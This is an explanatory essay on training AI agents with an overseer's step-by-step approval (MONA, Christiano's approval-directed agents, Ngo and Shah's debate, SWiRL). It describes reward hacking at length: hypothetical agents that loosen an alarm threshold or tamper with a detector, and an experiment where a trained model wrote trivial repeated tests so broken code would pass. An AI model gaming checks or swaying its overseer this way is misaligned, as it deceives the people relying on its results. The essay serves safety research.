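# Rewarding an AI's single actions by an overseer's prediction of their long-run effects

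## Why reward an action before its effects are known

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by letting it act, scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The system being trained is the agent, and everything it acts on, such as a game board or a code repository, is its environment. In each step, the agent takes an action and the environment responds. A task can take one step or thousands. At some or all steps, the agent receives a reward, which is a number representing how well it is doing. The overseer is whoever sets that number (a person, another AI model or the two together). The agent's policy is its way of choosing actions. A language model's policy is encoded in its weights, so making a behaviour more likely means adjusting them.

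Ordinary reinforcement learning looks past the next reward to the return, the sum of all rewards from a given step to the end of the task. If the task ends at step T, the return from step t is

G_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

where each r is the reward at one step. A chess player who gives up a knight and wins twenty moves later made a good move, and the return credits that move although the next few rewards would not.

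When a reward comes only at the end of a task, it is hard to tell which earlier actions led to it. In a task of 200 steps with a single reward of 1 at the end, the return is 1 at every step, so the simplest algorithms reinforce all 200 actions equally, including the ones that nearly made the attempt fail. Over many attempts the errors average out, because bad actions occur more often in failures than in successes. But this takes many attempts, and the algorithms can't learn from an attempt until it ends.

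An overseer can reward a single action immediately, using an estimate of how much it will help or harm later. There are two reasons to do this instead of waiting to measure the effects. Some effects are known too late to be of use, and some measurements are wrong because the agent has tampered with them.

### A repair that takes a month to judge

Suppose a company runs a data pipeline that collects sales records from its shops every night, cleans them and loads them into the accountants' database. One morning some records are missing, and an agent has to repair the pipeline. It could patch the symptom by rerunning the load and adding a rule to catch the stray records, and the figures would look right by noon. Or it could first write a test that reproduces the fault and fails until the fault is fixed, and then look for the cause.

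The test repairs nothing, so at noon the agent that wrote it is behind the agent that patched. Any value the test has comes from making the eventual repair more likely to hold, and the company finds out whether the repair holds only after a month of nightly runs.

Rewarding the agent for the state of things at noon favours the patch. Waiting a month to judge the results is closer to what the company wants, but it gives only one number per month. By then the agent has taken many other steps and engineers have changed the pipeline for their own reasons, so the number carries very little information about the test.

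### Results that come late

Agents now take on jobs long enough for this to matter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes about half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which proposed the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. The headline figure, which *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) credits to The Information, is that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

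That figure is second-hand, and horizons this long are hard to measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that predates the November update, METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. A horizon of one work week refers to how long the work would take a person, not how long the agent runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. The horizon still indicates how much work an agent can do before there is anything to score.

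OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, inside the company's own research teams, agents succeeded unaided on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks that would take four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

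None of these numbers includes the wait after the work is done. METR's established tasks have success criteria that a program can check, so they can be scored as soon as the agent stops. The pipeline repair might also take the agent only an hour, but the month-long wait for its results would start after that.

Training on results has worked best where the results can be checked quickly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. In one of METR's new tasks, models had to design evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs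 useful. That is what one would expect if slow and unclear results hold training back, though models could be bad at designing evaluations for other reasons.

### Results that mislead

Waiting to see an action's effects doesn't solve the other problem. Training always relies on a measurement of the outcome, and the agent may be able to tamper with the measurement.

Reward hacking means earning high reward through behaviour that the designer would reject. It is single-step if one action suffices and multi-step if several actions are jointly needed. Suppose the company judges the repair by an alarm that goes off whenever the number of records in the database differs from the number that the shops sent. An agent that writes a patch to fill each gap with an invented record has hacked the reward in a single step, because the counts match and the alarm stays off. In a multi-step hack, the agent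 first raises the alarm's threshold, perhaps while tidying up, and much later installs a sloppy patch that still loses a few records a night. Neither action would earn the reward by itself, since raising the threshold repairs nothing and the sloppy patch would have set off the old alarm, but together they lead to a month without alarms.

Training on the return will teach the agent this combination if the agent ever happens to try it. The quiet month reinforces every action that led up to it, including raising the threshold.

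Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people want, gives the example of an agent that defends a computer system and is rewarded whenever no attack appears to have happened. An agent that tampers with the detector so that it misses attacks then scores as well as one that keeps the attackers out. METR has to guard against something similar in its own evaluations, even though those tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria. It runs an agent six times on each task, looks for reward hacks with language models, keyword searches and human readers, and has several reviewers check the suspicious runs before it settles the scores. An agent in a live pipeline has a month to act and many more opportunities to game its reward.

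If the overseer instead judges the action when the agent raises the alarm threshold, it does so before a quiet month can influence the reward. The overseer predicts that a less sensitive alarm will leave faults unnoticed, so it gives the action a low reward.

An overseer who rewards an action before seeing its effects can still overrate it. If training also credits the action with later rewards, the agent can learn to act now in ways that make the overseer's later judgements more favourable. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a method Google DeepMind published in 2025, therefore combines the overseer's forecast with training in which only an action's own reward can reinforce it.

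### Christiano's approval-directed agents

Christiano described the underlying idea in December 2014, as an alternative to machines that pursue goals. In his example, an agent called Arthur estimates the rating that a human called Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In one concrete version, Hugh understands the situation, is asked to rate the action from 0 to 1 by how good it is, and takes a few hours to answer. Arthur doesn't need to ask Hugh each time, because it can learn to predict his ratings from the ones he does supply.

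Hugh, the overseer, should rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences, so his ratings already account for long-run effects. Arthur, the AI, considers only Hugh's rating of the action it is choosing. It doesn't try to maximise the sum of Hugh's future ratings, which would give it a motive to manipulate him.

How Hugh uses the rating scale can change which action Arthur takes. In Christiano's example, Arthur can drive across a bridge or take a detour. Arthur believes that the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. These ratings don't reflect that a collapse is far worse than a detour. If Hugh instead gives a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0 and the detour 0.995 whatever the state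 of the bridge, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour now has a higher one, so Arthur takes it.

Christiano saw two main advantages. First, the overseer, Hugh, only has to evaluate the next action, whereas giving a very capable machine a goal requires a way to evaluate outcomes, in principle the entire future. People can also start with a simple overseer and a simple agent and improve both together. Second, mistakes should do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, the agent, Arthur, becomes a listless worker and somebody soon notices, while a machine with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error. This second claim seems too optimistic if Arthur can search very widely, because with enough candidate actions, some will mislead Hugh through their descriptions alone. The usual reply is that Hugh, or whoever stands in for him, has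 to be smarter than the process that comes up with the actions.

The drawback is that Arthur takes an action only if it also looks good to Hugh, so the quality of its decisions is limited by the lesser of their two abilities. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if they aren't. Christiano later added that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an overseer who approves only of what he understands will never get them. Hugh could instead approve of an action because similar ones have turned out well before, and Christiano considers that kind of reasoning too important to give up. But Hugh's approval then depends on past results again, and if an earlier agent made the instruments record misleadingly good results, Hugh will approve of more actions like that agent's.

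In 2014 the proposal described how an agent chooses actions, but not yet how to train one. Christiano doubted then that a blind search over possible agents, judged only by their behaviour, could produce an agent like Arthur. He later came to think that gradient descent, which trains today's neural networks through many small weight adjustments, probably could. Hugh's rating can then be used as the reward during training.

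Christiano's later essay on reward engineering considers how an overseer should set the reward for a single action, and the first problem it lists is long time horizons. An assistant that cares only about human happiness might still do well to help with basic science that one day improves cancer treatment. An agent could in theory learn this from a reward for happiness, but it would have to learn from episodes that last for decades. Christiano asks the reader to imagine training an agent to handle a 40-year horizon. The only real approach he saw was to base the reward on what the overseer expects to happen, so the overseer has to forecast the consequences as well as judge how good they would be. He conceded that this makes the reward more complicated and in some sense limits the learner to the competence of whoever computes it. The agent may still act first, so that the overseer can use the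 short-term consequences, and any other data that training could have drawn on, to predict the rest.

An overseer's forecasts of long-run effects are noisy. If the overseer estimated Alice's happiness a year from now with and without a cup of coffee, then subtracted to find the coffee's effect, the errors in the two estimates would be much larger than that effect. To partly address this, Christiano proposes that the overseer compare two actions directly and state which is better in the circumstances and by how much. He hopes the error will then shrink as the difference between the actions shrinks.

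### From the action to the update

In the pipeline example, the agent proposes to write its test. The overseer sees the fault report, the relevant code, the agent's earlier steps and the proposed one. Writing a test is harmless enough that the agent may do it before the overseer judges the step, and then the overseer also sees whether the test runs and fails as it should.

The overseer then predicts how likely the repair is to last the month if the agent begins with this test, and how likely if it patches at once. The overseer also considers whether the step could do damage somewhere else.

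The agent can add an explanation, for instance that the same fault has already come back twice after quick patches. The overseer checks as much of the explanation as possible, in this case by reading the repair log, and revises the prediction if the claim is correct.

The overseer then turns the prediction into a number, called the approval, for how much it expects the action to help later. The total reward is the approval plus any immediate reward from the action. Training adjusts the agent's weights to make it more or less likely to write such a test in a similar situation, and one-step training bases this adjustment only on that total reward. The month's result comes too late to reward the test, but the company can use it to check how good the overseer's prediction was.

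## What the overseer estimates and how training uses it

In the pipeline example, the overseer predicts what reinforcement learning calls the action value. This value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in situation s and a stated policy chooses every action afterwards. Suppose the company gives a reward of 1 at the end of the month if the repair has held and 0 if it hasn't. The return is then 1 or 0, so an action's value is the probability that the repair holds.

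An action's value depends on the policy that continues the work, so we have to state that policy. A test that reproduces the fault is worth little if the agent never runs it. For simplicity, suppose the agent does the rest of the job as well as anyone could, whichever way it begins. The true values are then 0.50 for patching and 0.70 for writing the test first.

A situation also has a value, V(s), which is the return to expect before the agent has picked an action. If the agent currently patches three times out of four, the value of the situation is

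0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.55

An action's advantage is its action value minus this number. Writing the test has an advantage of +0.15 and patching has −0.05, so patching makes the agent's prospects slightly worse even though half of all patches hold.

Action values and advantages rank the actions in the same order, because V(s) is the same whatever the agent does next, but advantages are more convenient for training. The simplest algorithms make an action more likely in proportion to its reward. With rewards of 0.50 and 0.70, they would reinforce both patches and tests, and tests would become more likely than patches only over many attempts. With advantages of −0.05 and +0.15, patches become less likely from the start.

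### Cutting the task into single steps

Ordinary training adjusts the policy to make this sum as large as possible at every step i:

r(s_i, a_i) + the expected total of all later rewards

Many algorithms discount later rewards, so that they count for less the further off they are, but they still count. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace them with the overseer's judgement. Their agent learns to take the action with the highest

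r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, which the paper describes as the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Under that definition, r_I + r_A is the advantage. In the paper's proofs, r_A is instead the expected value of the situation the action leads to, and the sum is the action value. Both sums are highest for the same action.

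When the agent writes its test, r_I is 0 because the test repairs nothing, so the whole reward is approval. An overseer can also give a single number without separating the two parts, as in the paper's experiments with language models.

The training program needs only a small change. It records a whole attempt, splits it into single steps, adds the overseer's approval rating to each step's reward if it isn't already included, and then runs the usual update on each step as a complete task. Suppose the agent raises the alarm's threshold at step 40 of 200 and receives a reward of 1 at the end for the quiet month. In ordinary training, the return at step 40 is 1. In one-step training, the return at step 40 is the overseer's rating of that step, which is low, and the final reward of 1 reinforces only step 200.

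The agent can still learn to carry out long plans. The blog post *MONA*, by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, distinguishes two sources of foresight. Foresight via optimization comes from crediting an action with everything that follows it, which is usually where reinforcement learning gets most of its power. Foresight via reward comes from an overseer who gives higher reward to actions that look useful later. Training gives a MONA agent only foresight via reward. The agent can learn to write tests before repairs because the overseer predicts that doing so will help and rewards it.

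### What the agent still gains by influencing

Farquhar and colleagues prove that one-step training removes the agent's incentive to influence anything beyond the current step. They use a definition from Tom Everitt and others' earlier work: an agent has an incentive to control a quantity if it could score higher by setting that quantity directly. One can find these incentives by drawing a diagram with an arrow from everything in the task to whatever it directly affects. The agent has an incentive to control a quantity when a path of arrows runs from its action, through that quantity, to something that counts towards its score.

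In ordinary training, every later reward counts towards the score. Raising the threshold affects the next month's alarm readings, which in turn affect the final reward, so the agent has an incentive to control those readings, as it does every other later situation and reward. In one-step training, only the immediate reward and the approval for the current step count. The agent has an incentive to control these two, and also the immediate result of its action, because that result affects both. Later events affect neither, so the agent has no incentive to control them.

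Given the diagram, the proof takes a couple of lines, so the conclusion depends on whether the diagram is accurate. If the overseer waited for the alarm readings before setting the approval, the diagram would need an arrow from the readings to the approval, and the AI would again have an incentive to control the readings. So the approval must not depend on any consequences of the action that the overseer observes, which rules out several otherwise attractive ways to produce it.

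The agent also still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a human overseer believe that a bad action will turn out well. The theorem covers only what training rewards. Farquhar and colleagues concede that each step towards a serious multi-step hack could happen to be the one that looks best to people, and that an agent that has picked up goals of its own could take a single action that commits its later selves to pursuing them. Training wouldn't encourage this but might not prevent it.

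### What accurate approval guarantees

If the overseer's estimates are exactly right, one-step training costs nothing in performance. Farquhar and colleagues call approval ideal if it equals the expected value of the next situation under the best possible policy, and they show that an agent trained on ideal approval acts optimally. The proof works backwards from the end of the task:

1. The best return available after an action is its immediate reward plus the best return available from the situation it leads to. With ideal approval that is exactly r_I + r_A, so the agent's reward for each action equals the optimal action value, Q*(s, a).
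2. At the last step nothing follows, so the action with the highest Q* earns the highest possible return.
3. At the step before that, the action with the highest Q* earns the highest possible return as long as the agent acts optimally at the last step, which it does. The same argument then covers the step before, and so on back to the beginning.

"Optimal" here means optimal for the reward that the company measures. If that reward depends on whether the alarm stays quiet, the best possible policy may well raise the alarm's threshold, and ideal approval would reward the agent for doing so. The theorem therefore establishes that MONA can match ordinary training on any task, including tasks where matching it is undesirable. An overseer who wants a lasting repair has to predict whether the repair will last, not whether the alarm will stay quiet.

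The paper's other result is closer to practice, because nobody knows the best possible policy for repairing a data pipeline. It assumes only that the overseer knows how well a particular expert would do from each situation. The approval for an action is then the expected return if the expert takes over right after it. This makes r_I + r_A equal to Q_expert(s, a), the action value with the expert as the stated policy. Farquhar and colleagues show that the resulting agent does at least as well as the expert from every situation.

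To see why, suppose the agent chooses one action and then hands over to the expert. The agent picks the action with the highest Q_expert, and the expert's own choice was among the options, so the expected return is at least as high as if the expert had chosen every action. If the agent also chooses the next action before handing over, the same argument shows that the expected return doesn't fall. Repeating this step to the end replaces all the expert's actions with the agent's without lowering the expected return.

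The agent does strictly better when the expert can recognise better actions than the ones she habitually takes. For example, an engineer might patch whenever she is in a hurry, even though she knows her repairs hold more often when she starts with a test. An agent that imitates her will also patch, but one that learns from her ratings will write the test. Farquhar and colleagues describe imitation as a 0-step improvement on the expert and MONA as a 1-step improvement.

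The improvement from one step is limited, because an action can be excellent if the agent follows it up in a way the expert never would, but useless if the expert takes over. Such an action has a low Q_expert, so the agent won't learn it. The guarantee also requires the overseer to know exactly how well the expert would do, which no real overseer does.

### How much a wrong estimate costs

Suppose the overseer is somewhat too optimistic about the pipeline and estimates 0.55 for patching and 0.75 for writing the test, each 0.05 too high. The test still comes out ahead by 0.20, so the agent learns the right action. The estimated value of the situation also rises by 0.05, to 0.60, so the advantages stay at −0.05 for patching and +0.15 for the test.

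The ranking flips only if the overseer overrates the patch, underrates the test, or both, by a combined total of more than 0.20. That can't happen if each error is below 0.10, but it can with errors of 0.11, which could put the patch at 0.61 and the test at 0.59. On a scale that goes above 1, an overseer who overrated every action by 0.30 would still rank them correctly, because only the difference between the errors matters. Christiano relied on this when he proposed that the overseer compare two actions directly.

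The example generalises. Suppose every estimate is within e of the optimal action value, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Write Q̂ for the estimates, â for the top-rated action and a* for the best one. Then

Q*(s, â) ≥ Q̂(s, â) − e ≥ Q̂(s, a*) − e ≥ Q*(s, a*) − 2e

The first and last inequalities hold because no estimate is off by more than e, and the middle one holds because â has the highest rating. So the agent loses at most 2e by taking the top-rated action, provided it acts optimally afterwards.

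The agent won't act optimally afterwards, because it will keep following the overseer's estimates. If an otherwise perfect agent follows the estimates at the first step only, its expected return falls by at most 2e. Following them at the second step too lowers the return by at most another 2e. An agent that follows them at all T steps therefore loses at most 2eT. Satinder Singh and Richard Yee proved the corresponding bound in 1994 for tasks with no fixed end in which later rewards are discounted.

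Taken literally, the bound offers little reassurance. With errors of 0.05 and a repair that takes 200 steps, it allows a loss of 20, even though the whole repair is worth only 1. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than 0.10 would require the overseer's estimates to be accurate to 0.00025. I doubt any forecaster, human or artificial, comes close to that for a month-long outcome.

But the bound is very pessimistic, because it assumes that the overseer makes the worst possible mistake at every step. The agent can lose only on close calls, where some alternative is within 2e of the best action, because otherwise the best action gets the highest rating. If three of the 200 steps are close calls and the overseer's errors are at most 0.05, the agent loses at most 0.30 in total. Random errors also do less harm than constant ones. Training moves the policy a little at a time, so errors that differ from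 one judgement to the next tend to average out, whereas an overseer who always undervalues tests will steadily teach the agent not to write them.

The more worrying assumption is that the error is at most e for every action the agent could take. An agent that writes text or code has an enormous number of possible actions, and most are unlike anything the overseer has seen. If the overseer badly overrates just one bad action, that action can get the top rating.

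### People who judge actions by where they lead

There is some evidence that people giving feedback to an agent look ahead without being told to. In TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008, a person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval as it acts. The agent learns to predict these signals and takes the action with the highest predicted signal, without adding up future ones. They reasoned that the person has already taken an action's later effects into account. In 2012 Knox and Stone reported that because people give more praise than criticism, an agent that does add up future signals can earn more by going in circles and collecting praise than by finishing the task.

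James MacGlashan and colleagues, who developed a similar method called COACH, found in 2017 that people's feedback on an action depends on how the learner currently behaves. An action's advantage also depends on this. While the agent patches three times out of four, writing the test has an advantage of +0.15. Once the agent always writes the test, the situation is worth 0.70, the same as writing the test, so the advantage is 0. Dog trainers do something similar when they stop giving treats for a trick the dog has mastered.

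In 2024, Knox and other colleagues studied the comparisons that developers use to train chatbots, in which people pick the better of two pieces of behaviour. The usual assumption is that people pick the piece that collected more reward. If they instead pick the piece that falls less far short of the best possible behaviour, the system learns approximately an advantage from their choices. It should then be used to choose the highest-scoring action, rather than added up over a whole task.

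David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, told the AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan that the usual way of training from human feedback is in a sense already MONA, because it typically optimizes a single response.

Farquhar and colleagues regard the findings on human feedback as complementary to their own work and note that those findings don't focus on reward hacking. The findings also don't show how well people predict the effects of an action. A trainer can sincerely reward an action for the effects they expect and be wrong about them.

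### An agent that writes its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues' test-driven development experiment is the best evidence so far that one-step training changes what a language model learns. The agent reads a short programming problem and writes ten test cases, each consisting of an input and the output that correct code should return. It then rereads the problem along with its tests and writes code to solve the problem. The code's score depends on the agent's own tests, so the agent can make a high score easier to get by writing easy tests.

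The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fairly small Google model from 2024. A second copy of the model, which training did not change, rated the agent's tests. It gave each test 1 point if the input was valid and the expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 if neither was, then averaged the scores. Tests earned no credit for covering the problem thoroughly. The reward for the code was the fraction of the agent's tests that the code passed, minus 0.002 per character. The rating of the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the code.

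The researchers started from a public collection of simple Python exercises, removed errors and ambiguities with the help of a larger model, and added new problems. This gave them 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Each problem had ten to twenty reliable tests that were not used in the agent's reward, so the researchers could check whether its code worked. Gemini was already good at such problems, which left little for training to improve. So they told the agent that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, and let training overcome the instruction. They believe this subtly affected what the agent tried.

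Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, and the researchers ran each ten times with different random seeds. The only difference was that ordinary training also used the reward for the code to reinforce the tests the agent had written before it, whereas MONA reinforced the tests using only their own rating.

Observed return includes an agent's performance on its own tests. The agent from ordinary training had a higher observed return than the MONA agent but did worse on the held-out tests.

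The transcripts give a sense of how this came about. At first both agents made obvious mistakes, such as returning the larger of two numbers when the problem asked for the smaller. After 300 to 400 training steps both wrote better code, but their tests had begun to differ. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of each word in a text, the agent from ordinary training tested only single words and the empty text. The MONA agent also tested whole sentences, single letters and a lone space. (Both made errors in the expected outputs.)

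After about 500 steps, the agent from ordinary training was openly hacking the reward. Given a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as both the input and the expected output, and its code returned the input unchanged. Sorting the list properly would have taken only eight more characters, which would have lowered the reward by 0.016 at 0.002 per character. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

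This was a multi-step hack, since soft tests earn no extra reward by themselves and the broken code would fail good tests. The MONA agent also wrote soft tests by chance during training, but Farquhar and colleagues report that it still learned to write good ones. MONA doesn't prevent the task's single-step hack, which is to write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected output. The agents sometimes did this, and the penalty for long code was meant to cancel any reward they gained from it.

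It is less clear why the MONA agent wrote good tests. If the rater had judged only correctness, ten copies of a trivial test would have received the same reward as ten thorough tests, and one-step training would not have favoured either. Lindner told Filan that the rater was instructed to judge correctness but probably also gave higher ratings to more comprehensive tests, and that the researchers never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. He expected such a version to work too, because the model doesn't tend to write trivial tests to begin with and nothing would push it towards them. Filan wasn't convinced, because trivial tests are also the shortest and simplest to write.

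The rater's preferences can't explain the difference between the methods, because both used the same rater. In ordinary training, though, any preference it had for thorough tests competed with a code reward that counted ten times as much, and MONA removed that competition. Lindner defended such a preference as realistic, since a human overseer who can't judge tests perfectly would still find ten identical ones odd. I think that's fair, but it means the experiment mostly tests one-step training. It provides much less evidence about forecasting, because nobody asked the rater to predict how the tests would affect the code.

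### The same policy by another route

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that one-step training doesn't make an agent inherently safer. If the overseer's ratings are exactly the optimal action values of some reward function, then one-step training on the ratings and ordinary training on the reward function have the same optimal policy. To do well under either, an agent has to work out which actions lead to high reward much later, so both kinds of training might produce the same long-term planning, with the same dangers. Filan made a similar point to Lindner, saying that MONA is just ordinary reinforcement learning if the approval is the action value of the actual reward function.

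Ngo also showed that the equivalence holds in the other direction. Let M(s, a) be any set of ratings, however the overseer came up with them. Now define a new reward for each step: the rating of the action, minus the highest rating available in the situation s' that follows. Leaving out discounting, this is

R(s, a, s') = M(s, a) − max M(s', a')

where the maximum is over the possible next actions a'. The ratings M are then the optimal action values for R. So for any one-step training there is an ordinary training that favours the same policy.

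The algebra is correct. To see what it implies, suppose an agent repairs a pipeline in two steps. It can leave the alarm alone and then repair the pipeline properly, or it can raise the alarm's threshold and then install a sloppy patch that looks excellent to an overseer who relies on the alarm. In both cases, the overseer rates the second action highest among those available at that point.

| | Leave the alarm, repair properly | Raise the threshold, patch sloppily |
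|---|---|---|
| Rating of the first action | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Rating of the second action | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Sum of the ratings | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Sum of Ngo's converted rewards | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Ordinary training on the sum of the ratings favours the hack. One-step training favours leaving the alarm alone, because it compares only the first-step ratings, which are 0.60 for leaving the alarm alone and 0.40 for the hack. Ordinary training on Ngo's converted rewards also favours leaving the alarm alone. The conversion subtracts the next action's rating from the current action's reward, so the agent gains nothing by inflating the next rating. The hack's first action earns 0.40 − 0.95 = −0.55 and its second earns 0.95, for a total of 0.40.

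Ngo is therefore right that cutting off later rewards isn't the only way to get this behaviour. But nobody would write down the equivalent reward function without first having the ratings. Rohin Shah, who later co-authored MONA, asked in his reply why anyone who had the ratings would want to convert them into R. The ratings already show which action deserves the credit, and after the conversion the agent has to work that out again.

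Shah accepted that one-step training needn't produce an agent that thinks only one step ahead. He thought it mainly helps when the overseer makes mistakes, because a small error in a reward function can make a catastrophic outcome score highest, whereas a small error in approval probably can't. His example was an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to go round in circles because of a badly chosen reward. A person rating each action wouldn't have approved of the circling. Ngo answered that a person watching that closely could also have penalised the circling with an ordinary reward.

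Whether Shah is right depends on what counts as a small error. If it means that no number is off by more than e, the two methods have the same bound on loss. Rewards that are each off by at most e change the return of any policy by at most eT, so an agent that optimizes them perfectly loses at most 2eT, as with ratings. The methods differ when the error is large but occurs in only a few situations, such as those in which the agent has already raised the alarm's threshold. Ordinary training reinforces the steps that lead to those situations, while one-step training gives those steps no credit for what comes after.

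Ngo conceded that if an agent can raise its own feedback at certain steps, ordinary training will change its behaviour a lot and one-step training only a little. But he thought an agent was very unlikely to discover such tampering by chance, at least if it had to modify the code that trains it. He also objected to measuring an error by the number of situations it affects, because that number depends on how the task is described. In the test-writing experiment, an agent under ordinary training learned a milder form of tampering, weakening its own evaluation within about 500 steps. The researchers had designed the task to make this easy, so the result doesn't refute Ngo's guess about harder forms of tampering.

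Lindner gave Filan a different answer. He agreed that the best-scoring policy under one-step training could still hack the reward over many steps, but he thought training was unlikely to reach such a policy, because each change in that direction would have to earn approval by itself, before the hack had worked.

Shah thought that he and Ngo mainly disagreed about whether people can rate an action without estimating how good its consequences will be. Ngo expected that an overseer who rates well enough to train a competitive agent would have to predict and judge outcomes, and could save a lot of effort by waiting to see the real ones instead. Shah replied that people mostly follow habits and rules of thumb. For example, most people reject killing one person and using the organs to save five others, and he doubted that they reach that judgment by predicting outcomes. But he agreed that an overseer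 training an agent more intelligent than itself would probably have to focus on consequences.

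## Ways to produce the prediction

If a pipeline repair takes 200 steps and the company trains on 10,000 attempted repairs, the overseer has to rate two million actions. People can't rate that many, so a language model has to rate most of them, while people write its instructions and check samples of its work.

### How a language model rates one step

A program first assembles the text that the judge will read. When the agent writes its test, this text must contain only the task, everything the agent has done so far, its tools' outputs and the code of the new test. If developers record whole attempts and rate the steps afterwards, a carelessly written program can give the judge hindsight by including a later log entry or pointing to a repository that already contains the finished repair.

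The judge may know things that the agent doesn't. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to assign credit to an agent's actions, describes SWEET-RL, a method from Meta in which the model that evaluates the agent's turns has privileged information. The company could likewise give its judge records of earlier faults in the same pipeline.

The judge can also have tools. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how to train judges to run code before they decide. A judge earns full reward only if its verdict matches a reference answer, its output has the required format and its tool use is sound. A judge like this could run the agent's new test on a copy of the pipeline and find that the test never fails. But this training needs reference answers, and the answer for a month-long forecast isn't available until the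 month is over.

The judge is then given a question. A forecasting judge might be asked how likely it is that every record will arrive every night for a month if the agent continues from this point. Farquhar and colleagues prompted the judge to reason before giving a number. To rate a test case, for example, it works out the correct output itself and then compares it with the output the agent wrote. A program then extracts the number from the judge's answer.

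The judge can also answer several narrow questions instead of one broad one. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes the usual procedure for whole answers. A developer writes weighted criteria, the judge marks each one true or false, and the answer earns the total weight of the criteria it meets. For single steps in the pipeline, the criteria could be that the step makes the cause easier to find (0.5), leaves the alarm as sensitive as before (0.3) and is easy to undo (0.2). Writing a test meets all three and earns 1.0, while raising the alarm's threshold meets only the last and earns 0.2. The developer does most of the forecasting in advance by deciding which properties of a step make a repair last.

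Training needs advantages, and the judge can supply them without a separate estimate of the situation's value. The agent proposes several actions for the same situation, and the average of their ratings serves as that value. Proposing several actions takes few resources because nobody carries them out. For example, three patches rated 0.50 and one test rated 0.70 have an average rating of 0.55, which gives the same advantages as before: −0.05 for each patch and +0.15 for the test.

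Alternatively, the judge sees two proposals and picks the better one. A standard way to turn such choices into scores assumes that the probability of preferring action a to action b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of a − score of b))

If the judge prefers the test to the patch four times out of five, the test's score is higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. This difference is enough to rank the actions, but it isn't a probability of success.

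### Repeated judgements and cheaper copies

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so developers often ask it several times. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system that trains agents while people use them, has a judge vote +1, 0 or −1 on each action several times and uses the majority vote as the reward. The majority vote doesn't show how close the decision was. If the judge votes +1 on one action 70% of the time and on another 55% of the time, and otherwise votes −1, the majority of many votes is +1 for both. Using the average vote instead would give the first action a reward of 0.40 and the second 0.10.

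Averaging removes only the errors that differ between votes. Let s be the typical error of a single rating, m the number of ratings and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The typical error of the average is then

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

If s is 0.10 and ρ is 0.5, averaging five ratings reduces the error to about 0.077, and no number of ratings gets it below 0.071. Ratings from one model reading the same text are likely to share many errors. Rewording the question or adding a different model should therefore help more than repeating the same question to the same model.

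Rating each of two million steps five times takes ten million calls to the judge. Christiano's rule of thumb is that an overseer ten times as expensive as the agent should judge fewer than a tenth of the agent's actions. A smaller reward model can rate the rest. Developers collect examples of a situation, an action and the judge's average rating, then train the reward model to minimise the squared difference between its ratings and the judge's. The reward model learns the ratings the judge tends to give similar actions, so it smooths out the judge's random errors but copies the systematic ones. It also becomes less reliable as the agent learns to do things the examples didn't cover, so the judge has to keep rating new examples.

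### Agents trained on judged turns

The published system closest to this procedure is Step-Wise Reinforcement Learning (SWiRL), which Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues at Stanford and Google DeepMind presented in *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025). Their agent, Gemma 2, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, answered questions that require several searches or calculations. They first had Gemma make 50,000 attempts at 10,000 questions from HotPotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine information from several Wikipedia paragraphs. They then split each attempt into single actions.

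In SWiRL, Gemini 1.5 Pro rated each action after reading the question, the earlier actions and the tool results so far, but before any tool had responded to the new action. This rating was the action's only reward in training. The situations came from stored attempts, so an action during training could not change what the agent would face next. SWiRL is therefore one-step training on foresight feedback, although it was designed to improve reasoning, not to protect against reward hacking.

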